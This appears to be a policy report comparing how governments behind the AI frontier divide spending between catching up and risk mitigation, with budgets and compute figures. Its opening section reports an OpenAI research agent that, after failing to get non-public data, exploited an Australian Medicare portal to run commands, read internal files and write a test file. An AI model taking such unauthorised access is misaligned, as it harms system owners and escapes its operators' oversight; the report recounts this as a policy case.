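# How governments that trail the AI frontier choose between catching up and investing in risk mitigation

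## What does it mean for a government to trail the AI frontier?

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Every other government needs a policy towards technology that its own country cannot match. It can invest in catching up, which means narrowing the gap between domestically controlled AI systems and the best ones. It can also invest in risk mitigation, which means the research, testing, defences and rules that reduce harm from AI, whoever built it. The two aims often compete because money, computing power and expert staff are scarce. Foreign systems have also begun to cause problems in countries that did not build them.

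Australia had an early case in June 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent (an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found that it could pass commands to the server through the public query page without logging in. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file.

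According to an OpenAI spokesperson in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and a review found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

The Australian government was angrier about the timing. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It emailed an inbox for vulnerability reports from the public. Agency staff found the email during a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute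 learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Nobody in the Australian government had noticed the intrusion until that email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). No rule required OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic told parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

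One break-in at an outdated portal is weak evidence of any large danger. But Australia had not built or bought the agent and could not see the run in which it went astray. Staying out of AI development would not have protected the portal. The more general worry is ordinary hacking with better tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the cyber agencies of five allied countries, warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. It came out on 22 June, days after the break-in and long before the Australian government knew about the break-in.

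Trailing governments also risk losing access to foreign systems. In the same month, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

In this report, the "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and, by extension, the developers that build them. Australian government documents use much the same definition, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Because the definition depends on the date, a model can fall behind the frontier without getting worse.

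A trailing government is one that judges its country unable to match the frontier developers with its own resources. No single test score settles that judgement. Analysts at two think tanks have reached it about many countries. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), calls catching up "likely prohibitive" for individual national budgets. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole chain of AI production. In this literature, "middle power" usually means an advanced or influential state other than those two, and ECFR lists the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Many poorer states also trail, and many of them face a simpler choice between American and Chinese products.

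### What goes into a frontier model

A developer trains a frontier model by running a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts its training data well. Further training then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The developer also needs electricity, researchers, data and capital, as well as more chips to serve the finished model to customers.

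Chips are the best-documented of these inputs. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a digest of the research group's estimates. That leaves roughly 18% for everybody else. An older Epoch AI estimate of where large chip clusters were in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

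The world's total AI computing power is also growing very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 processor from the American chip designer Nvidia. At that growth rate, a country that added no chips for a year would lose more than two-thirds of its share. Even the leader is not self-sufficient, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

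*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a chip's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of the systems it covers remotely. Researchers in a country that trails the frontier can rent chips in Texas, while a data centre in that country may work entirely for a company in California. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

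The evidence on electricity is rougher. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country, and finds that they use more energy than those of any other region. A report by the insurer Allianz Trade says these 5,427 make up 45% of the world total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That is well short of 72%, presumably because a plain count gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant training site. For Europe, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 2 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by the end of 2026, most of it now in the Nordic countries. Power is one input that some followers can offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American projects running into limits on grid capacity, permits and political patience while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

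Figures on AI researchers by country are limited. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, cites The Economist's finding that China and the United States lead in top AI researchers. Training data is even harder to assign to a country, because developers gather so much of their text from the public web. Industrial data may be an exception. Brookings regards the records of Japanese factories and machines as an asset that outsiders cannot easily copy, though one more useful for robotics than for a general-purpose model.

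Trailing governments also face a gap in capital. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited by Brookings, which warns that the Chinese number omits much state-directed money. Brookings expects capital spending by five American technology companies to pass $700 billion in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's figure for the biggest companies is $670 billion, or about 2% of US economic output. A single frontier model costs far less, but a government trying to catch up would be trying to match spending on this scale.

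### Measuring the gap

People who call a country "behind" in AI may mean several things. One is delay. If a frontier model first scores 60% on a test in January and the trailing country's best model reaches 60% in October, the delay is nine months. Another is the difference in scores on the same day. If the frontier model in October scores 85%, the gap is 25 points. The gap in points can shrink while the delay stays the same. For example, a year later both countries may have models above 95% because the test has no harder questions, even though the trailing country is still nine months behind. A third measure compares inputs, usually shares of computing power, rather than models.

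The United States and China show how far such measures can diverge.

| Measure | United States | China | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Brookings |
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 to 1 | Brookings |

The lead almost disappears on test scores. *US vs China*, an unsigned website, reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. It cites Stanford's index and the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate. Even so, the contrast between a gap of a few points on this measure and a ratio of seven to one on another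 needs explaining.

A country can trail by more in computing power than in leaderboard scores, partly because a score belongs to one model, whereas the country's share of computing power covers everything its companies can train, test and sell. A developer short of chips can concentrate them on one good model and then struggle to serve it widely. Revenue figures suggest this is happening in China, whose six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate. Careful engineering also raises scores on particular tests. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its makers chose and cleaned their training data well.

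Estimates of China's computing power are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds.

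The right measure depends on what a government wants to know. If a ministry needs a domestic model to translate documents, translation test scores are enough. Officials preparing for when criminals can download capabilities that only frontier companies have now will want to know the delay in months. A finance minister weighing a bid to catch up will find the country's share of computing power sobering, because it affects what the country can build next.

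China is a contender rather than a trailing government, although it trails the United States on every measure above. Its developers produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with eight from South Korea, a strong performer for its resources. It has its own AI chips, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China also supplies models to other countries. Brookings describes Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for another country to build its own. In July 2026 Beijing launched an international AI organisation with 29 founding members. Australia and South Korea may come to depend on AI systems from China or the United States.

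### What public money can buy

Australia is again a useful example because its government has announced something under every heading, starting with capability research and computing power. In August 2026 Albanese said he wanted to attract investment in frontier AI and large data centres for training (MLex, *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license*, 2026). Such a data centre counts towards catching up only if domestic developers have a right to use its chips; otherwise, the country gains some jobs and a large electricity customer.

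A government can instead spend on adopting foreign systems and get much of the economic benefit without building its own. But these new tools run on old computer networks. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes official advice to Australian agencies to fix basic security first, because frontier AI is cutting the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from days to hours.

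Safety research and evaluation come next. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves. In November 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new systems and share what it learns, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that there were calls after the Medicare breach to give the institute more money and staff.

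Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harmful use or failure of AI, and much of the work it requires is not AI work. Tony Burke's *Securing Our Future* sets out an extra A$89.3 million over four years for cyber security, including national exercises and the protection of essential services. After the breach, the government services minister ordered a simpler fix, moving the old portal's data to a newer, better-protected government site, which would also help against human intruders.

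Albanese's government also plans a regulator that would enforce security standards, run independent evaluations of models and penalise companies that break the rules. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

These uses require different scarce resources, so some compete heavily with each other and others barely do. They compete most for people. Evaluation teams want people who can train large models, because finding out what a model can do often means retraining it or building tools around it. A national AI laboratory and a safety institute will therefore try to hire the same few hundred specialists, in competition with companies that pay more than either. In Australia, the planned regulator will also need testers, and unless it borrows the institute's, both bodies will recruit from the same small pool.

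Catching up and risk mitigation compete less for chips than for people. Testing a finished model usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Safety research that trains or alters models needs more, so it competes directly with capability work for time on a public cluster. Resilience and adoption mostly need security engineers and ordinary software staff, so they compete with each other more than with a national laboratory.

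Some spending helps a government both catch up and reduce risk. A team that can evaluate models for dangerous behaviour can also advise a health ministry on which AI product to buy. Better cyber defences limit the damage from a hostile or misbehaving AI agent, and they let agencies adopt AI with less fear of what it might expose. A public computing cluster can serve university safety researchers as well as local start-ups, if someone reserves time for the researchers before a national model project uses up the capacity.

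## How have trailing governments divided their money?

Governments that trail the frontier have put most of their AI money into computing power, domestic models and domestic companies, and much less into the institutes that study AI's dangers. Of the governments compared here, the United Kingdom comes closest to an even split, and South Korea and Japan are furthest from one. In both countries, the safety institute's latest known budget, which is a year or two old, is well under 1% of what the government now plans to spend in a year on models and chips. Nearly all the sums in this section are plans, and governments rarely publish what they actually spend.

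### The United Kingdom

The British government started with safety, founding the AI Safety Institute with an initial £100 million in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit, according to a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office. ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* (2025) reports that the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it more work on national security and crime.

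Larger sums for capability followed in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years. It included £2 billion for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts the institute's share of that at £240 million and a new Sovereign AI Unit's at up to £500 million. The rest pays for things like a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing, university courses and AI in public services. In the review, the government also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Pinsent Masons.

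In its 2025 spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million a year after that. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations.

In April 2026 the UK government launched the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund that appears to be the money from the Spending Review under a new name. The fund typically buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million in young British AI companies and offers them time on public supercomputers. That support can help a start-up with an unusual idea, but it won't pay for a frontier model. The government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* links the fund to "changing geopolitical realities". The technology secretary made the same case at more length in April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), which called AI the engine of both economic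 and military power, pointed to the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips, and concluded that Britain needed greater control.

The autumn Budget of 2026 moved the balance back towards security, with another £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The trade body techUK adds this up to at least £415 million for AI security, against £140 million for Sovereign AI, in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Some of the security money will also build capability, since £100 million of it is for a laboratory that applies AI to detecting biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

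Ministers gave two reasons for the package. One was that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. The other, given by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was that Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

### Canada

Canada announced its spending on catching up and on risk mitigation together. In 2024 Justin Trudeau's government promised C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for a safety institute, as The Logic reported. The C$2 billion covers five years. According to *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* (2025), a review by the law firm Bennett Jones, C$700 million of it is for private data centre projects and C$1 billion is for public infrastructure. The remaining C$300 million is mostly to help companies and researchers pay for computing time.

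Mark Carney's government went further in the autumn of 2026, announcing an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large AI models. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) describes both this investment and the November budget's main new promise, to give Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. The government hasn't put a price on that promise, because it plans to guarantee financing for data centres or commit to buying some of their capacity. Bell Canada's planned 1.2-gigawatt complex in Saskatchewan is a C$52.5 billion investment. At that rate, 500 megawatts would cost about C$22 billion, and private investors would presumably have to supply most of it.

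Safety spending has also grown, from a low base. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that the June 2026 national strategy contained another C$50 million for the safety institute and C$700 million for subsidised computing time. In September Canada committed C$150 million, three times what the strategy gave the institute, to LawZero, a Montréal organisation that develops AI meant to be safe by design. Germany committed €100 million to the same organisation. BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) reports that the Canadian government is also considering a Technology Stability Board to assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control.

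Carney gave safety, reliability and sovereignty as the strategy's principles, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy*. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, put more emphasis on commercial concerns. In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), he complained that Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, but then "someone else harvests it". He also said big companies were buying up computing capacity before smaller Canadian ones could get any.

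### The European Union

In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Eighteen member states are taking part.

Most of the EU's money for its seven planned AI gigafactories would come in a second stage, and only if the sites expand. Money.ro's *UE vrea șapte gigafabrici AI* reports that up to four sites can each get at most €100 million at first and €400 million more if they expand, while up to three larger sites can each get at most €200 million and then €800 million. If all seven go ahead and expand, the EU would provide up to €1 billion in the first stage and €4 billion in the second. National governments would presumably supply another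 €5 billion.

The Commission's stated reason is dependence on foreign providers. Its executive vice president for technology sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, called access to computing power on this scale a "strategic necessity". A Commission report to the European Parliament in June warned that relying on American cloud companies exposes data to access from abroad and could disrupt services. McNeil adds that European leaders fear other countries could use that dependence against them.

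In 2023 the EU was best known in this field for negotiating its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by level of risk. The law remains, but the Commission has since put much more emphasis on building and using AI. It launched an AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 and later proposed simpler rules to cut companies' compliance costs. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026) mentions funding calls worth up to €1 billion for AI adoption. The EU has no separate safety institute like Britain's. The Commission's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law, so its budget would be hard to assign to either task.

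### South Korea

South Korea probably has the largest yearly AI budget of the five. It set aside 9.9 trillion won for 2026 (Money Today, *향후 1~2년, AI 강국 도약 위한 골든타임*, 2026). In September the government proposed raising AI funding by 67% in 2027, which implies about 16.5 trillion won (Yoo, *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, 2026).

South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry will get 9.4 trillion won (about US$7 billion) for AI. Of this, 4.6 trillion won is for AI chips, data and specialist training, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

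Much of this money is for a national AI model. The September proposal included 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin processors, Nvidia's newest (Seoul Shinmun, *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 '성장 승부수' 띄운다*, 2026). Funding for the model's training data would rise from 30 billion won to 800 billion in one year (Lee, Newspim, *과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*, 2026).

The safety institute is tiny by comparison. In 2025 it had an operating budget of 7.2 billion won, and the government set aside another 11.6 billion for AI safety research, according to ZDNet Korea. It had 21 staff in the first half of that year. Its first director promised in 2024 that it would not act as a regulator or get in the way of Korean companies expanding abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. However, Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) lists 70 billion won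 in the 2027 plan to help small and medium-sized companies respond to AI threats, almost four times the 2025 total for the institute and safety research.

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and a senior budget official called the next year or two a "golden time" to do so. The government is also worried about a shrinking working-age population and stagnant productivity, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung told parliament in November that a Korean model would be "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). Spending policy has changed considerably since 2023. The previous government cut spending on research and development, and Lee's restored it in 2026 before directing increases towards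 AI.

### Japan

Japan came late to large AI budgets. The industry ministry's budget for chips and AI rose to about ¥1.23 trillion for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, nearly four times the previous year's, according to Verdict's *Japan allocates $7.9bn for advanced chips and AI*. It included ¥387.3 billion for domestic models, data and AI that operates robots. In June the ministry chose a consortium led by the technology group SoftBank to build a national model. The project can receive up to ¥1 trillion (about US$6.2 billion) over five years, but funding after the first year depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). According to Chen, the project is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese AI and make Japanese manufacturing more competitive.

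Japan's safety institute opened in February 2024, early by international standards. In its comparison, the Cabinet Office lists 31 staff, including people on loan from other bodies, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It lists about 200 staff for Britain's institute and concludes that Japan's has far fewer people and far less money. Its purpose also differs from that of Britain's institute. In *AISIの活動紹介*, its director, Murakami (2026), describes the aim as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

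Japanese officials have reason to care about how widely AI is used. A government survey for 2024 found that 27% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States. *AISIへの期待* (Saito, 2026), a presentation by a Cabinet Office official, shows that survey alongside figures for private AI investment, in which Japan also does badly. If people aren't using AI because they don't trust it, safety work may do more for adoption than another domestic model would.

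### India, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Comparable pairs of figures are harder to find for these four governments. Saito puts private AI investment in 2024 at US$1.16 billion in India, US$1.51 billion in Australia and US$1.77 billion in the United Arab Emirates, all more than Japan's US$0.93 billion, but these figures are little evidence of public priorities. Australia's clearest recent figure is for extra cyber security funding, which is separate from any money for its safety institute or planned regulator.

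### Comparing the sums

| Government | Computing power and domestic models | Safety or security institute | AI regulators | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £500m for Sovereign AI, 2026-27 to 2029-30; up to £750m for a supercomputer, period not stated | £240m, 2026-27 to 2029-30; £120m more from the 2026 Budget, period not stated | | Civil Service World; Pinsent Masons; HM Treasury |
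| Canada | C$2bn over five years from 2024; up to C$1.6bn for Cohere, 2026 | C$50m in 2024 and C$50m in 2026, periods not stated | | Bennett Jones; Gowling WLG; The Logic; iPhone in Canada |
| European Union | Up to €10bn in two stages, building from 2027 | | | The Decoder; Money.ro |
| South Korea | 4.6tn won for chips, data and talent, 2027 | 18.8bn won including safety research, 2025 | | The Korea Times; ZDNet Korea |
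| Japan | Up to ¥1tn over five years from fiscal 2026 | ¥380m, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | | Chen; Cabinet Office |
| India, Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | | | | |

A government with an empty cell may still spend money in that category, and may have published a figure. Funding for AI regulators is especially hard to compare, and Australia doesn't have such a regulator yet. The EU's row reflects the bidding terms in The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026).

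The columns usually cover different periods, so dividing one by another would be misleading. The exceptions are Britain and Japan, which have each published figures for both purposes over the same period.

Britain's £2 billion AI plan includes £240 million for the institute over the same four years. The remaining £1.76 billion is about £7.30 for every pound spent on safety, but it includes university courses and public-sector software, which do little to close the gap with the frontier. If only the £500 million for Sovereign AI counts as catching up, the ratio is about 2 to 1, though adding the supercomputer would raise it. The ratio for the whole programme drops to about 3 to 1 if all of the autumn Budget's AI money covers the same four years and biosecurity and cyber defence count as risk mitigation.

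Japan's ratio of development to safety funding is much higher. For fiscal 2026, ministries requested ¥91 billion for AI research and development and ¥3.6 billion for "ensuring the appropriateness" of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. That is 25 to 1, and the request predates the ¥387.3 billion for domestic models. Another Cabinet Office table lists ¥360.5 billion for "creating AI" and ¥24 billion for making it trustworthy, or 15 to 1. Both safety figures include work outside the AI safety institute, such as countering disinformation.

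Canada's two promises of 2024 would give 40 to 1 if the C$50 million also covered five years.

These ratios leave out private money, which can be far larger than the public sums. A single Bell Canada project is worth 26 times as much as Canada's 2024 computing strategy. Private money can also support risk mitigation. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory.

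One-off purchases also distort the comparison, because a government buys a cluster once and uses it for several years but pays an institute's salaries every year. Japan is now moving items from supplementary budgets into its regular one, which will make AI spending appear to jump. According to Jiji Press's *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026), that change helps explain why the industry ministry's request for fiscal 2027 is about 2.5 times the previous year's.

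Chips also complicate the ratio because they can be used for both capability and safety work. The ratio counts spending on Britain's public computing network as capability, even when researchers use the network to test safeguards. No government in the table publishes how much of its public computing time goes to safety work.

Safety work is also often cheaper than catching up. South Korea's proposal works out at 390 million won for each new processor. At that price, the country's entire safety budget for 2025 would have bought 48 processors, too few to help it reach the frontier but perhaps plenty for a small testing team. A spending ratio of 25 to 1 therefore doesn't prove that a government is neglecting safety. Staff numbers are better evidence, and the Cabinet Office's own assessment of Japan's institute is better still.

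### Announced and spent

Canada has announced some of the same AI money twice. Its 2025 budget included C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from funds set aside in 2024, according to MobileSyrup (2025). The Dais (2025), a policy institute, calculated that almost 90% of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. In late 2025 a member of the Senate of Canada (2025) was still asking the government how much of the 2024 money it had used. Sources also differ on the size of the 2026 strategy. Gowling WLG gives C$2.7 billion, while iPhone in Canada counts C$2.86 billion of new money and C$6.6 billion in all.

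South Korea's figures are firmer because they have gone through a legislature, but they are still easy to misread. Seoul Shinmun reported 5.2 trillion won for the national model in September, President Lee said 4.7 trillion in November, and the final budget has 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent. The decline probably reflects different categories rather than cuts, since the ministry's September lines for computing power and training data already came to 4.65 trillion.

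The other large sums are further from being spent. Bids for the EU's gigafactories were due on 12 November 2026, and construction will not start before 2027. Japan's ¥1 trillion is a maximum. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends. The British institute's yearly allocation is probably the most dependable figure, because it mostly pays for an existing team.

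### Why the splits differ

A government with a domestic industry to support might be expected to favour capability. South Korea fits this pattern well, although its strength is in memory chips rather than models. Samsung and SK hynix are two of the world's three biggest memory-chip makers, and taxes from the chip boom are helping to pay for the AI budget (Khaleej Times, *South Korea flags record 2027 budget of over $530 billion*, 2026). Canada also has a developer to support, Cohere, and the EU has the French developer Mistral, though the EU's gigafactories are for many kinds of users.

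Britain and Japan fit poorly with the idea that a strong AI industry tilts government budgets towards capability. According to Saito's figures, private AI investment in Britain was US$4.52 billion in 2024, the highest of the 15 countries listed apart from the United States and China. If the idea were right, Britain's budget should lean the most towards capability of the five. Japan had about a fifth as much private investment, but its budget leans far more towards capability than Britain's. The Japanese government seems to be using public money to create an AI industry that private investors haven't built, partly to help the country's existing manufacturers.

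Alliance with the United States explains less, because Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan and most EU members are all American allies and have divided their money very differently. An alliance can also encourage either choice, since an ally that trusts its access to American models can concentrate on testing them, while one that doubts its access has a reason to build its own. Britain partly fits the first case, with privileged access for its institute and credits from American companies for its new laboratory.

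Doubts grew with the American cut-off of June 2026, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The cut-off may have strengthened the case for the Japanese and South Korean programmes, but it can't have started them, because Japan's cabinet had approved its ¥387.3 billion in December 2025 and South Korea was already spending trillions of won. India, Singapore and the Emirates, which have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, would make a better test if their budgets were easier to compare.

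Britain best fits the explanation based on perceived risk. It founded its institute at the time of the 2023 summit, and its security-heavy 2026 Budget came soon after a flaw in the programming language PHP temporarily took 32 government services offline. OpenAI's technology had found the flaw, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. Canada partly fits. It has funded LawZero and is considering a safety board, but its stake in Cohere is more than ten times the size of its LawZero commitment.

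South Korea fits only if risk includes the risk of being left behind. Lee has described this as the time "when global AI dominance will be determined", and his government has budgeted accordingly. But all five governments perceive risk in that sense, so it can't explain why they differ. Japan also fits poorly, because its officials openly consider their safety institute too weak, yet the first large budget for domestic AI still went mainly to models and chips. The ¥24 billion for trustworthy AI includes money for a "fundamental strengthening" of the institute, so the gap between Japanese officials' concern and their spending may narrow.

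## What would catching up take?

Catching up can mean at least four things: matching the best model in the world, staying a fixed number of months behind it, leading in one specialised field, or running a modest model under national control. The cheapest might cost $15 million in computing time, and the most expensive hundreds of billions of dollars. A minister who promises "sovereign AI", meaning AI under the state's own legal and practical control, could have any of the four in mind.

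To match the best model, a country needs everything a frontier developer has, including chips and electricity. It also needs to do original research, because copying published work will leave it behind.

Staying, say, nine months behind the leaders is easier than matching them. The follower can read about methods that already work, buy chips more cheaply and train on older models' answers. But it has to keep training new models as often as the leaders do.

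Leading in a specialised field takes data and customers that competitors lack. According to Brookings, middle powers have their most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI, which draws on their strengths in manufacturing and robotics. A modest national model needs a small, capable team, legal rights to the weights and enough domestic chips to run it. It only has to be good enough to do essential work if foreign models become unavailable.

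### The cost of matching the best model

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year. The estimate comes from *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his views, and is very uncertain because nobody has tried such a project.

Most of the money would go on data centres. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, describes South Korean plans for 18.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2035 at a cost of $919 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. One gigawatt would be a fairly modest start for a frontier developer. Thinking Machines, an American start-up whose best open model is well behind the frontier, has already signed a deal for more than that.

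The cost of training a model is mostly a share of the cluster's cost, so adding the two would count the same chips twice. If a one-gigawatt cluster lasts five years, three months of its time is worth about $2.5 billion. Electricity is extra, and experiments and failed runs take more cluster time.

Salaries are a smaller part of the cost. A thousand specialists at an assumed $2 million a year each would cost $2 billion a year. On these rough assumptions, a minimal attempt with a single gigawatt would cost about $52 billion in its first year, excluding electricity. Recruiting the specialists may be harder than paying them. Kan and colleagues report that South Korea's government offered each team in its national AI competition about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, and only one team accepted.

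Money alone wouldn't secure the chips either. Kan and colleagues point out that South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but has no large domestic supplier of leading AI chips, and can't guarantee access to the newest foreign ones by spending more. Most middle powers are in the same position, so even a project meant to end dependence on the United States would probably start by buying chips from Nvidia, an American company.

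The cost also recurs, because the world's AI computing power more than triples every year and a country has to keep buying chips just to hold its share. Better chips make each unit of computing power cheaper, so the cost grows more slowly than the computing power does, but a country using last year's cluster would still be at a disadvantage in training next year's best model. Leicht expects the cost of his project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

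South Korea's research budget gives a sense of scale. The government will spend 39.4 trillion won on research and development in 2027, according to Segye Ilbo's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조* (2026). At about 1,350 won to the dollar, one year of Leicht's project would cost 169 trillion won:

- That is 4.3 times the country's entire public research budget.
- It is also about a fifth of all planned government spending, which Cho (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*, puts at 825 trillion won.
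- The bare one-gigawatt attempt would cost about 70 trillion won in its first year, or 1.8 times the research budget.

A six-month delay would add 135 trillion won, more than three years of South Korean public research spending, to Leicht's total. Costs this large help explain why his project is meant for a coalition.

### South Korea's moving target

South Korea has made the most systematic publicly funded attempt to catch up. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build a national model that performs about 95% as well as the world's best. Fifteen consortia entered, and that August the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Motif Technologies, a start-up, was among those rejected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The ministry planned to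 drop one team every six months and give more support to the rest.

Public support was small by frontier standards. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of the five teams and spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts that all five could use.

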